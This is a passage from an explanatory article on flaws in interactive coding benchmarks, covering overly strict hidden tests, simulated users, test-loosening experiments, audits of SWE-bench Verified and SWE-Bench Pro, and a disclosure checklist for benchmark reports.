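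Suppose this task appears in an interactive benchmark and the simulated user knows only what is in the issue. If the agent asks what to return, the user has no answer. The agent follows the existing convention, and the user approves the fix because the crash is gone. The hidden test then fails, and an analyst may conclude that the agent misunderstood the user or gave up too early.

When a task involves several such choices, the tests can fail most good solutions. If there are three independent choices and a sensible agent matches the tests on each one 70 percent of the time, it will pass only about 34 percent of the time (0.7³), even if everything else is perfect.

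The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the rest. To check whether the failed solutions were wrong, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks. Of 2,186 solutions that had failed, 61 percent then passed. Some of these may still be wrong, because loosening a test can let bad code through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of failed solutions passed.

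Counting all the newly passing solutions would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the 30 submissions, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. Because the gains are uneven, submissions only a few points apart could change places. Ding found that the ranking stayed stable, but on another benchmark and after removing tests instead of loosening them, so the two results are compatible. Overly strict tests seem to distort scores more reliably than they distort rankings.

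OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later audited it and found similar problems. An automated review flagged 27.4 percent of the tasks as broken, and human reviewers flagged 34.1 percent. The problems included overly strict tests, missing requirements and tests that accepted incomplete fixes.

### Repairing the tests without giving away the answer

The simplest fix is to add the missing names and values to the request, but this makes it less like something a user would type. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines another risk, that hints taken from the reference solution reveal how to solve the task. For vague requests, it would be better to test the program's visible behavior wherever possible and supply any necessary names separately.

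In UserSWE, if the agent implements the right behavior through a different interface from the one a test uses, the judging model can propose a change to the test and count a pass on the new version. A model from another family reviews the verdict before it takes effect. This keeps reasonable solutions from failing because of their interface, but given Aggarwal and Hu's 29 percent figure, researchers should also run the modified tests on solutions they know to be wrong.

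Other benchmarks check the description against the tests before any agent attempts the task. *E2E-SWE* (2026) requires the description to state every tested behavior unless it follows from a standard convention. One reviewing model checks this without seeing the reference code. After trial runs, a reviewer decides whether each failure came from an error in the code or in the test.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three models from different families had to agree that each description was specific enough, and all 4,404 descriptions in the benchmark passed. But the paper acknowledges that the writers and reviewers saw the hidden tests. Someone who already knows that the answer is "0-0-0" may find a vague description clearer than an agent would.

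When a simulated user reveals the requirements, a reviewer doing these checks should compare the tests with what the user said in each session. Even if the prompt for the simulated user is complete, the user may not tell the agent everything in it.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

*Relic* (2026) gives a useful rule for hidden tests: designers may hide the test cases but not the requirements. If a description asks for JSON support, a test can use a JSON file the agent has never seen, but it shouldn't require YAML support. An interactive benchmark can hide a requirement at first, as long as the agent has a fair chance to learn it before grading.

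Benchmarks also need maintenance after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how tasks can change when packages, websites or other outside resources change, so researchers should report the benchmark version with each score. The table below lists what readers need to interpret a score from an interactive coding benchmark.

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Where the opening requests come from and which users they represent | Beginners, maintainers and company developers leave out different things |
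| The simulated user's model, full prompt and tools | Changing only the user model moved a τ-bench score by almost 9 points |
| What the user knows at the start and whether its goals can change | A fixed list of requirements tests only unsaid requirements |
| Results with at least two user models, and with people on a smaller set of tasks | The ranking may depend on the simulator |
| Results with all requirements in the first message, but the same procedure, number of turns and feedback | Extra turns and test reports can raise scores on their own |
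| How many failed runs lacked a requirement because the user never stated it | The agent may not be at fault |
| How much tested behavior the user states, the repository implies, or neither | Tests may demand arbitrary choices |
| Who checked the tests, and whether they had seen the reference solution | Knowing the answer can make a description seem clearer |
| How many rejected solutions were correct and how many accepted ones were wrong | Loosening strict tests can let bad code through |
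| Whether more than one final design can pass | A fixed key may penalize an agent that helps the user find a better goal |
| The number of runs, the cost, and the user messages per task | A higher score may require much more of the user's time |
| The benchmark version and any repairs since release | Scores from different versions may not be comparable |
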